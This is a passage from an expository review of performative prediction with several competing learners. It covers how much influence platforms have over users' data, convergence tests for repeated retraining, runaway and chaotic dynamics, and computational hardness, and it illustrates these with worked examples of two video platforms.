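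These tests all compare algorithms that belong to one company. A regulator or a rival may instead want to know how much a whole platform can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for this. They take the set of actions that the company could realistically choose and ask, for each action, how far the average user's data would move from their present state. The largest such move is the company's *performative power*:

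P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here z(u) is user u's data now, and z_f(u) is what it would be after action f. Any single action an investigator can test gives a lower bound on P. The investigator doesn't need to know the company's objective or who its competitors are.

Suppose both video platforms schedule 3.33 minutes and A could choose anything from 0 to 10. The largest change A could make is an increase of 6.67 minutes. With B's schedule held fixed, this would move viewing on A by 0.2 times 6.67, or 1.33 minutes, and viewing on B by 4 minutes. A therefore has three times as much power over B's data as over its own, which an investigator who examined only A's log would miss.

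The measure also helps to choose between the two kinds of settled outcome, Nash equilibria and stable points, because the distinction matters much less when every company has little power over its own data. Such a company can gain little by steering. Hardt and colleagues show that, compared with steering, refitting to past data raises its loss by at most four times P, multiplied by the rate at which its loss changes with the data. At a Nash equilibrium in which every company has little power, each model is also close to the best fit to current data.

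Companies that each have little power can still have a lot of influence together. In one of the paper's examples, each user picks one of many identical companies at random. As the number of companies grows, each one's power shrinks, and the equilibrium approaches a stable point. But if the companies colluded, they would have all the power of a monopoly and would choose the performative optimum instead.

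Competition and outside options reduce power more directly. Suppose a lender approves applicants above a cut-off, and applicants can improve their applications with effort. If a loan is worth $500 to an applicant and the best alternative is worth $400, the applicant will put in at most $100 worth of effort to qualify. The upper limit on the lender's power is proportional to this surplus and is zero when the alternative is just as good. A lender that can set a separate rule for each applicant can achieve the largest effect that the surpluses allow.

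With two lenders whose loans are perfect substitutes, each lender's power at a symmetric equilibrium is zero, however valuable the loans are. Both already use the lowest cut-off that doesn't lose money. A lender that raised its cut-off would lose its applicants to the other, so nobody would change an application to satisfy it. Economists have similarly found that two sellers of identical goods can be enough to drive prices down to cost. The lending result depends on applicants comparing both lenders and immediately choosing the better one. People who use two video apps out of habit, or who have friends on only one of them, are much less free to leave.

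### The web search experiment

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power on live services without the companies' cooperation. They built a Chrome extension that rearranged Google and Bing search results before the user saw them. It chose an arrangement at random for each new search and kept it if the user repeated the search or reloaded the page. Rearranging the results took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for users to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited.

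The 85 participants used the extension in their everyday searches from September 2023 to January 2024. After discarding each person's first four days and some unreliable records, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. With the normal order, users clicked Google's first result in 43% of cases. When the extension swapped that result with the second, its share of clicks fell to 24%, a relative drop of 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

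The effect was larger when combined with other changes. On searches where Google normally shows a box of shopping results, the researchers compared pages with and without the box and advertisements. Adding both and moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 66%. Such searches made up only 3.2% of the total, but the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in a case about this kind of conduct. It had accused Google of demoting rival shopping services while displaying its own prominently.

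Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used an example to show how this translates into power over a particular business. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive while it is among the top two results. They took 66% as the loss at the top position, reduced it by a fifth to be cautious, and multiplied the three factors. By this estimate, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

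In every arrangement tested, the first result received the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by clicks alone could therefore use any of several orders and collect clicks that supported that order, much as a stable model looks best on the data it produces. Google's normal order still seemed to reflect relevance, because its usual first result drew more clicks in the top position than the other results did when moved there.

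The researchers recruited people they knew or contacted directly, so the exact figures may not hold for the public. The Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places, which makes the general size more credible. The Bing results, from only about 600 searches, suggested an even larger effect but were much less certain. The experiment measured only immediate clicks on one service. To estimate how Google changes Bing's data, researchers would have to follow the same people across both services and track changes in their later searches.

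### What other field evidence suggests

A prediction's influence can jump at a cut-off, so its shape matters as well as its size. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are unlikely to graduate on time and labels those beyond a cut-off as high risk. Pupils just on either side of the cut-off have almost the same score but different labels, so a jump in graduation rates there would point to an effect of the label. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but cannot rule out that it had no effect.

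A jump like this does not always make the whole dataset jump. If pupils' scores are spread out, moving the cut-off slightly relabels only a few of them, and the average changes smoothly. But if many pupils have nearly the same score, a small change in the model can relabel them all at once. An analyst therefore needs to know how many people are near the cut-off as well as how strongly each would react.

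Recent experiments on recommenders have mostly found small effects on users' opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' views about policy. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how many hostile political posts people saw on X. After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

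Small short-term effects could still accumulate, and they may not reverse. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports that switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of their political opinions to the right, but switching others the opposite way had no comparable effect. If the training data also shows this pattern, a distribution map that depends only on the current models is wrong, because users' behaviour also depends on their earlier feeds.

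These results are consistent with the large effects in web search, because changing what someone clicks is much easier than changing what they believe. Retraining mostly uses clicks and viewing times, so an analyst of the feedback loop should measure effects on these first. Opinions matter for judging whether the outcome is good, and they may alter behaviour slowly over many rounds.

### How uncertain is the predicted outcome?

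Estimates of influence contain errors, which carry over to any equilibrium calculated from them. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for both stable points and Nash equilibria with several learners.

To reach a stable point, each learner refits its model to a finite sample in every round. The sampling error changes the model, which changes the next round's data, so part of each error carries into later rounds, including the rival's. Zhang and colleagues show that with large samples the accumulated error is approximately normal, and they give a formula for its size. Their result requires the learners' influence on the data to be weak enough for a standard guarantee that retraining converges, and the two platforms meet this condition.

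Suppose the platforms' viewing times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes and each company refits to 400 visits. An analyst who looked only at the last round would calculate a standard error of 0.1 minutes. Once errors from earlier rounds have built up, the correct standard errors are about 0.124 minutes for A and 0.127 for B. Ignoring the feedback would make the confidence intervals about a fifth too narrow.

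To estimate a Nash equilibrium, the analyst must also know what would happen under models that nobody has deployed. Zhang and colleagues first fit a formula for how the data respond to all the models, then calculate the equilibrium it implies. To make better use of limited data, they combine real observations with a machine-learning model's predictions and correct for the errors in those predictions. The intervals allow for sampling error in the fitted formula, but they describe the equilibrium of the best-fitting formula. That equilibrium may differ from the real one if the formula has the wrong shape, for example because it leaves out a jump in how the data respond.

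Small errors can also affect one kind of equilibrium far more than the other. Suppose an analyst studying the platforms that earn money from watching time knows every influence except A's effect on its own users, which could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. A will settle between 3.0 and 3.7 minutes if both companies simply retrain, but if both foresee their influence, A's schedule at the Nash equilibrium could be anywhere from 5 to 13 minutes.

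## Testing whether repeated retraining will settle

An analyst who studied either video platform alone would badly underestimate where it settles. If B scheduled no short video, A would settle at 1.25 minutes, and B without A would settle at 1.11. Together they settle at 3.33. If the influences were somewhat stronger, the two would never settle together, even though each would still settle alone. Several published tests use the sizes of the influences to predict whether retraining will settle. They all extend the same short argument about a single learner.

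### The argument for one learner

Suppose a learner could deploy either of two models that are a distance d apart. Three quantities limit how far apart the resulting models could be after one round of retraining.

1. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move. The two models produce datasets that differ by at most εd.
2. The *smoothness*, β, limits how much a change in the data tilts the loss. At any given model, the slopes of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd.
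3. The *curvature*, γ, is the least amount by which the slope rises for each unit of distance from the best model. Mathematicians call a loss with positive curvature everywhere *strongly convex*.

The loss on the first dataset has zero slope at the model that fits it best. The loss on the second dataset therefore has a slope of at most βεd at that model. Since this slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, the best fit to the second dataset is at most βεd/γ away.

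One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, each round changes the models less than the last, and they converge to a stable point, which further retraining does not change. There can be only one stable point, because if there were two, retraining would have to move them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues proved this theorem in 2020 and wrote the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity. With squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the sensitivity must be below 1. Without a rival, Platform A has a sensitivity of 0.2, so each retraining leaves it one fifth as far from 1.25 as it was before.

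Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. To show why curvature matters, Perdomo and colleagues use a loss proportional to yw, where the model w can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and the data are y = εw. The loss is a straight line in w, so unless y is 0, the best model is at one end of the range. Deploying 1 makes y positive, so retraining gives −1, which makes y negative, so the next retraining gives 1 again. The model alternates between the two forever, however small the sensitivity ε is, even though 0 is a stable point.

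### One constant for several learners

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues apply the same argument to each learner and then combine the results. Let rᵢ be the factor εβ/γ for learner i, where ε now measures how far learner i's data can move when the whole set of deployed models changes by one unit. If the whole set moves by d, learner i's next model moves by at most rᵢd. By Pythagoras' theorem, the whole set of next models then moves by at most

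√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) × d

If the aggregate constant is below 1, there is exactly one stable set of models, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. For A, r is √(0.2² + 0.5²), or 0.54, and for B it is 0.61. The aggregate constant is therefore √(0.54² + 0.61²), or 0.81. This is above the limit of one half in the test for Nash equilibria but below the limit of 1 here, so the distance to the stable point falls by at least 19% a round. When the platforms start equal, it actually falls by 30%.

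The condition gets harder to meet as more learners join the market, because each one adds a term to the sum. If all learners have the same r, then r must be below 0.5 for four learners and below 0.1 for a hundred.

Many systems update the deployed model each round by moving it one step down the slope of its loss on the latest data, instead of refitting it fully. The theorems for these gradient steps originally had tighter limits because of how they were proved, not because of any real danger. With squared error, a step of size 0.5 reaches the best fit exactly, so it is the same as full retraining. But the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers only sensitivities below 0.2 at that step size, and below 0.5 however small the step. A's influence on itself is 0.2, just outside the guarantee, even though A settled at 1.25 under the same procedure.

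For several learners, Narang and colleagues first require the aggregate constant to be below about 0.29. They call this limit slightly suboptimal and show by a longer argument that any constant below 1 is enough if the steps are small enough. That argument also covers a learner that takes each step from a single noisy observation. Learning takes 1/(1 − constant)² times as many steps as it would from data that nobody influences, which is about 28 times as many for the two platforms.

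### Keeping track of who influences whom

A single constant doesn't show which learner affects which, so Mahrous and Di Pietro use the influence matrix. Each entry is the most that one learner's deployment can change the slope of another's loss, divided by the curvature of that loss. With squared error and viewing times that respond in proportion to the schedules, the entries are the influences in the example.

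| | A now schedules 1 minute more | B now schedules 1 minute more |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A's next schedule | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Change in B's next schedule | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each platform's gap is its distance from 3.33. A's next gap is at most 0.2 times its current gap plus 0.5 times B's, so it can't exceed 0.7 times the larger of the two. The same is true of B, because its row also adds up to 0.7. The larger gap therefore shrinks by at least 30% every round, from any starting point.

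The argument also works when the rows have different totals, as long as we measure the gaps in suitable units. Suppose the rows were 0.1 and 1.2 for A, and 0.3 and 0.1 for B. A's row adds up to 1.3, which looks dangerous, but A responds mainly to B, and B doesn't respond much to either system. If we measure A's gap in units of two minutes and B's in units of one, the larger gap again shrinks to 0.7 of its size each round.

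Suitable units exist exactly when the matrix's *spectral radius* is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it rescales certain patterns of disturbance without otherwise changing them. Here the eigenvalues are 0.7 and −0.4, so the spectral radius is 0.7. If both platforms are a minute too low, both will be 0.7 minutes too low after retraining. If A is 5 minutes too high and B is 6 too low, A will be 2 minutes too low and B 2.4 too high, so this pattern changes sign and shrinks to 0.4 of its size. Every starting point is a mixture of the two patterns. When B started at 2 and A at 1, B's schedule fell to 1.8 and then jumped to 2.5 because of the sign-changing pattern, which soon died out.

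Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that a spectral radius below 1 guarantees a unique stable point for any number of learners, and that the distance to it eventually shrinks by nearly that factor each round. Two platforms that both start at 1 minute are 2.33 minutes short of the stable point. Each retraining multiplies this gap by 0.7, so after 12 retrainings it is 0.03 minutes, and the platforms are within 1% of the stable point. Their squared errors add up to 0.98 in the first round and shrink by about half each round, so they total at most about 1.92 however long the platforms run.

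Real retraining never finds the exact best fit. If each new schedule misses it by up to 0.1 minutes, the errors feed into later rounds, but the schedules still end up within 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or 0.33 minutes, of the stable point.

The spectral radius improves most on the aggregate constant when there are few direct influences between learners. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of k learners in a ring, each of which influences only the next, with strength c. The spectral radius is c, because a disturbance is multiplied by c at every step around the ring, while the aggregate constant is c√k. With 100 learners and c = 0.9, the aggregate constant is 9, so the ring fails the older test by a wide margin even though retraining settles.

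More learners can still make a market less stable. If each of k learners influences every learner, itself included, with the same strength c, both tests give kc, so with a hundred learners the guarantee fails once c reaches 0.01. But if new companies take a share of the same audience and everyone's influence falls in proportion, kc stays the same.

A market can pass the test and still settle slowly. At a spectral radius of 0.7, a disturbance takes about 20 rounds to shrink to a thousandth of its size. At 0.99 it takes almost 700 rounds, or about two decades at a few dozen deployments a year. By then the influences would have changed, but Mahrous and Di Pietro assume they stay fixed.

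Disturbances may grow before they shrink. Suppose B's influence on A were 5 and A had none on B, with the platforms' influences on themselves still 0.2 and 0.1. The spectral radius is only 0.2, but if B's schedule is one minute too high, A's will be 5 minutes too high in the next round, then 1.5 and then 0.35. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulation of a hundred learners with one-way influences and a spectral radius of 0.5, the average distance also rose before it fell. An operator who can't tolerate a large temporary swing needs to check more than the spectral radius.

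### Platforms that are safe alone and unstable together

The difference between the tests becomes important if all four influences in the example grow in proportion.

| Influences multiplied by | Own influence of A and B | Aggregate constant | Spectral radius | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Settles at 3.33 minutes |
| 1.25 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 1.02 | 0.875 | Settles at 8 minutes |
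| 1.5 | 0.30 and 0.15 | 1.22 | 1.05 | Keeps growing |

In the second row, the aggregate constant fails and the spectral radius correctly shows that the platforms settle. They take 34 retrainings to come within 1%, almost three times as many as before, and they end up at 8 minutes instead of 3.33. A 25% increase in influence has more than doubled the amount of short video. When a system is close to the threshold, an analyst can therefore correctly predict that it will settle but be very wrong about where.

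In the third row, each platform easily passes the single-learner test. Alone, A would settle at 1.43 minutes and B at 1.18. Together they schedule 2.05 minutes in the second round, 3.15 in the third and 4.31 in the fourth, and each rise is 5% larger than the last. After 36 retrainings, or about a year, the equations give 102 minutes per visit. Neither company would have predicted this growth from its own influence alone, though users' available time would stop it at some point.

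With two learners, one can check this by hand. Provided that each learner's own influence is below 1, the spectral radius is below 1 exactly when

(influence of A on B) × (influence of B on A) < (1 − A's own influence) × (1 − B's own influence)

The left side is the product of the platforms' influences on each other. The right side shrinks as each platform's influence on itself grows. In the third row the left side is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and the right side is 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595, so the condition fails. These platforms would settle if they influenced only themselves or only each other, and in the latter case the spectral radius would be 0.82. If influence between two platforms runs in only one direction, the left side is zero, so platforms that would each settle alone still settle, however strong that influence is.

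The companies would find it hard to notice the problem early. The first three rises in the schedules are 0.88, 0.77 and 0.67 minutes in the stable second row, and 1.05, 1.10 and 1.16 minutes in the unstable third row. With the same standard error of 0.1 minutes in each fit as before, the first few rises could easily appear to be shrinking when they are growing.

### How sharp the threshold is

The third row describes a system with a spectral radius just above 1 that doesn't settle, which also proves that no general guarantee can extend past 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro wanted a stronger result that covers every possible learning method as well as retraining. They construct a family of markets with a spectral radius of 1 + ε, where ε now stands for the excess over the threshold. Each market has a hidden property with two possible values, and its value determines which side of zero the stable point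 is on. The smaller ε is, the further apart the two possible stable points are.

They then add so much noise that no method can reliably tell the two cases apart within 1/(2ε) rounds. A set of models nearer to the wrong stable point adds at least a fixed amount to the learners' loss every round, so their expected total loss grows in proportion to time. At a spectral radius of 1.05, the result covers the first ten rounds, even if the learners pool everything they observe.

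This finding is much weaker than the guarantee for a spectral radius below 1. It concerns specially built markets and a limited period, after which the learners may well work out which case they are in. It also depends more on the noise than on the threshold. Every step of the proof still works with 1 − ε in place of 1 + ε, so noise of this size causes the same loss at a spectral radius of 0.95. The guarantee is unaffected only because it assumes that each learner finds the exact best fit, as if it had unlimited data. Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge that the two results make different assumptions about the data.

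A spectral radius above 1 doesn't prove that a particular market is unstable either. The matrix records the size of each influence but not its sign, so an analyst who knows the signs should use them. If B's clips in the third row instead draw viewers away from A, the influence of B on A becomes −0.75, but the influence matrix and its spectral radius of 1.05 stay the same. A rise at B now lowers A's schedule, which in turn lowers B's, and the disturbance oscillates and shrinks by about 15% a round on average.

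### Two other tests

An exact test is possible when the data change in proportion to changes in the models and every learner uses squared error. *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (Wang, Yau and Wai, 2023) studies this case, using one network for which learners affect each other's data and another for which learners cooperate. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, its condition on the spectrum of the network is both necessary and sufficient, so retraining will not settle if the condition fails. Their own matrix test is not exact, but it applies to any loss with enough curvature.

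*Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* also relates the effect of a change in the data to each learner's position in the network. With the two platforms, if A's users began to watch 0.1 minutes more for reasons unrelated to the schedules, the stable point would rise by 0.21 minutes on A and 0.14 on B. The same change among B's users would raise it by 0.12 on A and 0.19 on B.

The original tests are also hard to apply because they use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the data move, and estimating it takes a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of features. Under the finite-sample theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, a learner with ten features and one outcome would need roughly a hundred billion observations per round to estimate this distance to an accuracy of 0.1. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary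 Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring the tilt in the loss directly. A company can compute the slope of its loss at the same model on last month's data and on this month's, then divide the difference by how far all the deployed models moved. If the companies' ratios, combined by Pythagoras' theorem as before, give a number smaller than the curvature, retraining settles.

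This is easier to measure because it needs no separate estimates of ε and β. But the mathematics requires the largest ratio over the whole region that the models pass through, and companies observe only the path their models took. If both platforms start at 1 minute, their schedules rise together and the combined figure is 0.70 instead of the true 0.81. The lower figure is the real rate of shrinkage on this path, but a disturbance in another direction could behave differently. For finite samples, Zhong and colleagues also require twice as much curvature, and the platforms fail this version of the test even though they settle. Their test also fails needlessly for the ring of learners, because it still uses one combined number.

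### Which assumptions real systems break

**Curvature.** The original theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex for every single observation. Farina and Perdomo point out that the two most common losses in machine learning, squared error and log loss, don't satisfy this when a model has several features, unless engineers add a penalty on large parameters. For example, a visitor who never watches sport gives no information about the parameter for sport, so changing that parameter doesn't change that visitor's loss. The results of Narang and colleagues and of Mahrous and Di Pietro require curvature only in the average loss. Squared error meets that condition if the users differ enough in every respect.

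Neural networks violate even the weaker version, because very different sets of parameters can produce the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This describes users more naturally, since they react only to what they see, but the paper covers only a single learner. For large recommenders that influence each other, the spectral radius is at best a guide to whether retraining will settle.

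**Smooth response.** If a decision changes abruptly at a cut-off and many people have nearly the same score, the data can jump when a model changes slightly. The sensitivity is then infinite, and none of these tests can pass. Zhong and colleagues say their results hold for arbitrary distribution maps, but those results also require the change in slope to stay in proportion to the change in the models.

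**Simultaneous retraining.** Competitors don't retrain on the same day, but their models can still settle. When either video platform retrains, its new gap is at most 0.7 times the larger of the two current gaps. Once both have retrained at least once, in either order, the larger gap has fallen by at least 30%. Narang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for gradient steps when each learner updates at random times. The convergence rates change by factors that depend on how often the most and least active learners update. Both arguments assume that users have fully reacted to the current models before anyone collects new data.

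Companies often train on several months of logs, which mix the effects of several past models. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that including data from earlier rounds lets a single learner converge in a broader class of problems. Whether it helps in a given market depends on the direction of the influence. If a traffic forecast has an influence of −1.2, each extra car forecast keeps 1.2 cars away. Refitting to the latest round then makes the forecast swing between too high and too low, with errors that grow by 20% each round. Refitting to the average of the last two rounds makes the errors shrink by about 23% a round in the long run. The video platforms have the opposite influence, because more scheduling leads to more watching. In their unstable case, the same averaging only slows the growth in errors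 from 5% a round to about 3%.

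## When mutual influence is too strong for retraining to settle

Refitting to the average of the last two rounds stabilised the traffic forecast with an influence of −1.2, but it barely slowed the two video platforms whose influences were 1.5 times as strong. The traffic forecast *overshoots*, meaning that each correction goes past the stable point and lands further away on the other side. The platforms' schedules *run away* because users respond to each rise with a still larger rise in viewing, so refitting keeps pushing the schedules in the same direction. Smaller steps cure only overshoot, so an analyst needs to know which failure is happening.

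### Overshoot and runaway growth

Suppose a learner moves only part of the way to the best fit. If s is the share of the gap that it closes each round, then

next w = w + s(z − w)

When the data respond with an influence of a, each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by 1 − s(1 − a). If this factor is negative, the model overshoots the stable point. If the two platforms start equal, they behave like a single learner with a = 1.05.

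| Share of the gap closed (s) | Factor for the traffic forecast (a = −1.2) | Factor for the platforms (a = 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2, growing swings | 1.05, growth |
| 0.5 | −0.1, settles quickly | 1.025, slower growth |
| 0.1 | 0.78, settles slowly | 1.005, much slower growth |

When a is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every step size. The platforms' equations have a stable point at −20 minutes, but any schedule above it moves further away. Only an outside limit can stop the growth. If both companies cap their schedules at 60 minutes, they reach the cap after 28 full retrainings, or after 269 if they close a tenth of the gap each time. Users then watch 64 minutes, so 60 is still the best schedule allowed, and further retraining changes nothing. An analyst predicting where these platforms end up needs to know the cap more than the exact influences.

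Two learners can also overshoot when their influences on each other have opposite signs. Suppose neither affects its own data, each extra minute on A adds 2 minutes of viewing on B, and each extra minute on B takes 2 minutes away from A. With full retraining, their distance from the stable point doubles every round, and the direction of the gap keeps turning. If each learner moves only a fifth of the way to its fully retrained value, the distance shrinks by about 11% a round. The opposite signs make this pair easy to stabilise, unlike the runaway platforms, even though its influence matrix has a spectral radius of 2 and theirs has 1.05.

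### When no stable model exists

Retraining can also fail because no stable model exists. In the cut-off example of Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens only if the forecast is at most one half. The best fit is 1 after any forecast up to one half and 0 after any higher one. No forecast is the best fit to its own outcome, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

Smaller steps reduce the swings without ending them. If a forecaster closes a tenth of the gap each round, the forecast eventually stays between 0.45 and 0.55 but keeps crossing the cut-off, so the event keeps switching between happening and not happening even though the forecasts look almost settled. For a school that gives extra help to pupils below a cut-off, those switches would matter much more than the small changes in the forecast.

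A random mixture of forecasts does better. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.5 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The event happens after the first forecast and not after the second, so the average squared error is about 0.255. On the same outcomes, the best single forecast is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore about 0.005 from stable, and moving the second forecast closer to 0.5 makes this gap as small as we like.

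### From overshoot to chaos

The swings can become irregular even when a unique stable point exists and the data respond without jumps. Piliouras and Yu proved this for learners that all predict the same outcome. Each model is a list of weights on d features. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If θᵢ is learner i's list and x holds the features, the outcome is

y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ) · x + noise

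The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The baseline θ₀ describes the outcome without any learners, and λᵢ is learner i's influence, such as a hedge fund's capital. The minus signs make the predictions self-defeating, so this is a model of overshoot. The total influence, L, is the sum of the λs.

If no feature is redundant, this market has exactly one stable point, which is also the total optimum. All the learners fit the same data with the same squared error, so they have the same model at a stable point. If learner i foresaw its own influence there, the slope of its loss would be 1 + λᵢ times the slope it sees with the data held fixed. A positive multiplier doesn't change which model is best, so the stable point is also a Nash equilibrium. For the learners' total loss, the multiplier is 1 + nλᵢ, so by the same reasoning the stable point is the total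 optimum. Unlike the platforms that earn money from watching time, these learners lose nothing by ignoring their influence, provided they reach the stable point.

The learners update their models by a rule called *exponentiated gradient*. Each round, a learner finds the slope of its loss with respect to each weight, multiplies the weight by e^(−η × slope), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The *learning rate* η sets the size of the steps.

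Piliouras and Yu proved two results about this rule. First, for any fixed influences and under some technical conditions, the learners converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough. They can start from any models with only positive weights, and their rates can differ within a fixed ratio. The proof compares the learners' small steps with a smooth motion that always goes down a bowl-shaped function, whose lowest point is the stable point. The steps shrink near that point, so the learners converge to it instead of hovering nearby.

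Second, for any fixed learning rate, however small, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough. This theorem covers two features and a shared learning rate. Chaos, as Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke defined it, means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and repeatedly move apart again. The system also has cycles of every length. In the proof, all the learners start with the same model and therefore stay identical, so one number describes the whole market. Piliouras and Yu show that this number can cycle through three values when L is large. Li and Yorke had proved in 1975 that such a cycle implies both chaos and cycles of every length.

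The theorem doesn't show that a typical starting point leads to chaos, since even an uncountable set can be a negligible share of all starting points. The proof also requires the two features to vary by different amounts.

### A simulation with fourteen units of influence

Piliouras and Yu's simulation shows what the swings look like. The two features are independent, with variances of 3 and 7, and the baseline is zero. A model is then a single number p, the weight on the first feature, and the update is

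next p = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)))

If p is 0.7, the exponent is zero and p stays the same, so 0.7 is the stable point. Close to it, each round multiplies p's distance from 0.7 by the formula's slope, 1 − 0.21 × 20η(1 + L), where 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3.

| Learning rate η | Total influence L | Slope at 0.7 | Result over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14 | 0.94 | Settles |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.50 | Settles |
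| 0.05 | 14 | −2.15 | Irregular swings |

The pattern was the same when the learners estimated their slopes from small random samples.

In the third row, starting at 0.2 gives 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. Starting at 0.201 gives almost the same numbers at first, but after 19 updates the first path is at 0.30 and the second is at 0.56. An analyst who knew the exact equations but measured the starting model to only two decimal places could forecast the next few rounds but not the twentieth.

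The formula also shows how many learners the market can have before the swings stop shrinking. Suppose each has an influence of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05. With eight learners, the slope is −0.89, so the swings shrink. With nine, it is −1.10, and the models end up alternating between about 0.57 and 0.83. A company's system can therefore start to swing because a ninth learner entered the market, even if the company changed nothing. This assumes that newcomers add influence instead of taking a share of a fixed pool of capital.

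One company can't fix the problem alone. With 14 such learners, cutting every learner's learning rate from 0.05 to 0.03 would restore stability. But if only one learner stopped updating, at 0.7, the slope for the other 13 would still be −1.94, too steep for them to settle. Six of the 14 would have to stop before the rest could settle. In their slides on the paper, Piliouras and Yu list as an open question how to learn while avoiding chaos.

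The swings increase the loss even though the models' average is nearly right. Over the first 19 rounds from a start at 0.2, the models average 0.698, but the average loss is 645. It would have been 474 if every learner had stayed at 0.7. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) found the same problem among drivers who learn which of two roads to take by a closely related rule. The usual equilibrium analysis predicts the lowest possible total travel time, but the actual total, averaged over time, can be as large as the model allows.

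The numbers in the simulation don't represent a realistic market, though. At L = 14, the outcome moves 14 times as far as the shared prediction, in the opposite direction. Always predicting zero would give a loss of 413 on the data produced at the stable point, which is better than 474, but the weights must add up to 1, which rules this out. The useful conclusion is that a learning rate that was safe when a learner had few rivals can become unsafe as their total influence grows.

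### Why a better search may not find a stable model

A stable model always exists if the data respond without jumps, the losses are convex and the models have a bounded range. It exists for much the same reason that a self-consistent election forecast does. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that no method is likely to find a stable model efficiently in general once retraining can increase the distance between two models even slightly.

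Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a stable model is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. They use a standard technique, quickly translating every case of the Nash problem into a case of the stable-model problem, so any fast method for finding stable models would also find Nash equilibria fast. Computer scientists have no method for finding Nash equilibria that stays fast as games grow, and Anagnostides and colleagues consider one unlikely.

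The translation is short. Many equilibrium problems amount to finding a point x that some rule T leaves unchanged, so that T(x) = x. Suppose that after a learner deploys x, the data are

z = (1 − c)x + cT(x)

With squared error, retraining moves the model to z, so the model is stable only if z = x, which happens exactly when T(x) = x. Finding a stable model therefore solves the original problem. If c is small, the data mostly repeat the deployed model, and retraining can multiply distances by at most a factor barely above 1. But the smaller c is, the more accurately one must find the stable model, because any error in it corresponds to a larger error in the original problem.

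The problem remains hard even with squared error and data that respond in proportion to the model. The difficulty comes from the limits on the parameters, without which one could solve the equations directly. Each parameter may end up at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations for 20 parameters. Because squared error splits into a separate part for each parameter, the same example also describes a market of many companies that each set one number, as the video platforms do. Finding a set of schedules that is stable for all of them is just as hard.

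Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that a method that learns only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining returns needs, in the worst case, a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about computation. Companies that retrain are using such a method, so above the threshold we have no general reason to expect them to find a stable point in a reasonable time, even if one exists.

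These are worst cases, and many markets will be easier. Two platforms with one parameter each are simple to solve at any strength of influence. An efficient method also exists just above the threshold, but only in a very narrow band. Ignoring constants, if the tolerated error is 0.1, the band extends to only about 1.0001 times the threshold.

### What learners with no regret achieve together

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. Their result uses *regret*. After T rounds, a learner's regret is the total loss of the models it deployed, on the data it actually saw, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. A *no-regret* algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T, so average regret per round approaches zero.

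If every learner in a market runs such an algorithm, the record of their joint deployments is a stable mixture, with an error no larger than the highest of any learner's average regret. Drawing from the mixture means picking a past round at random and deploying the models that all the learners used in that round. This holds however strongly people respond and however many learners there are, and it allows jumps.

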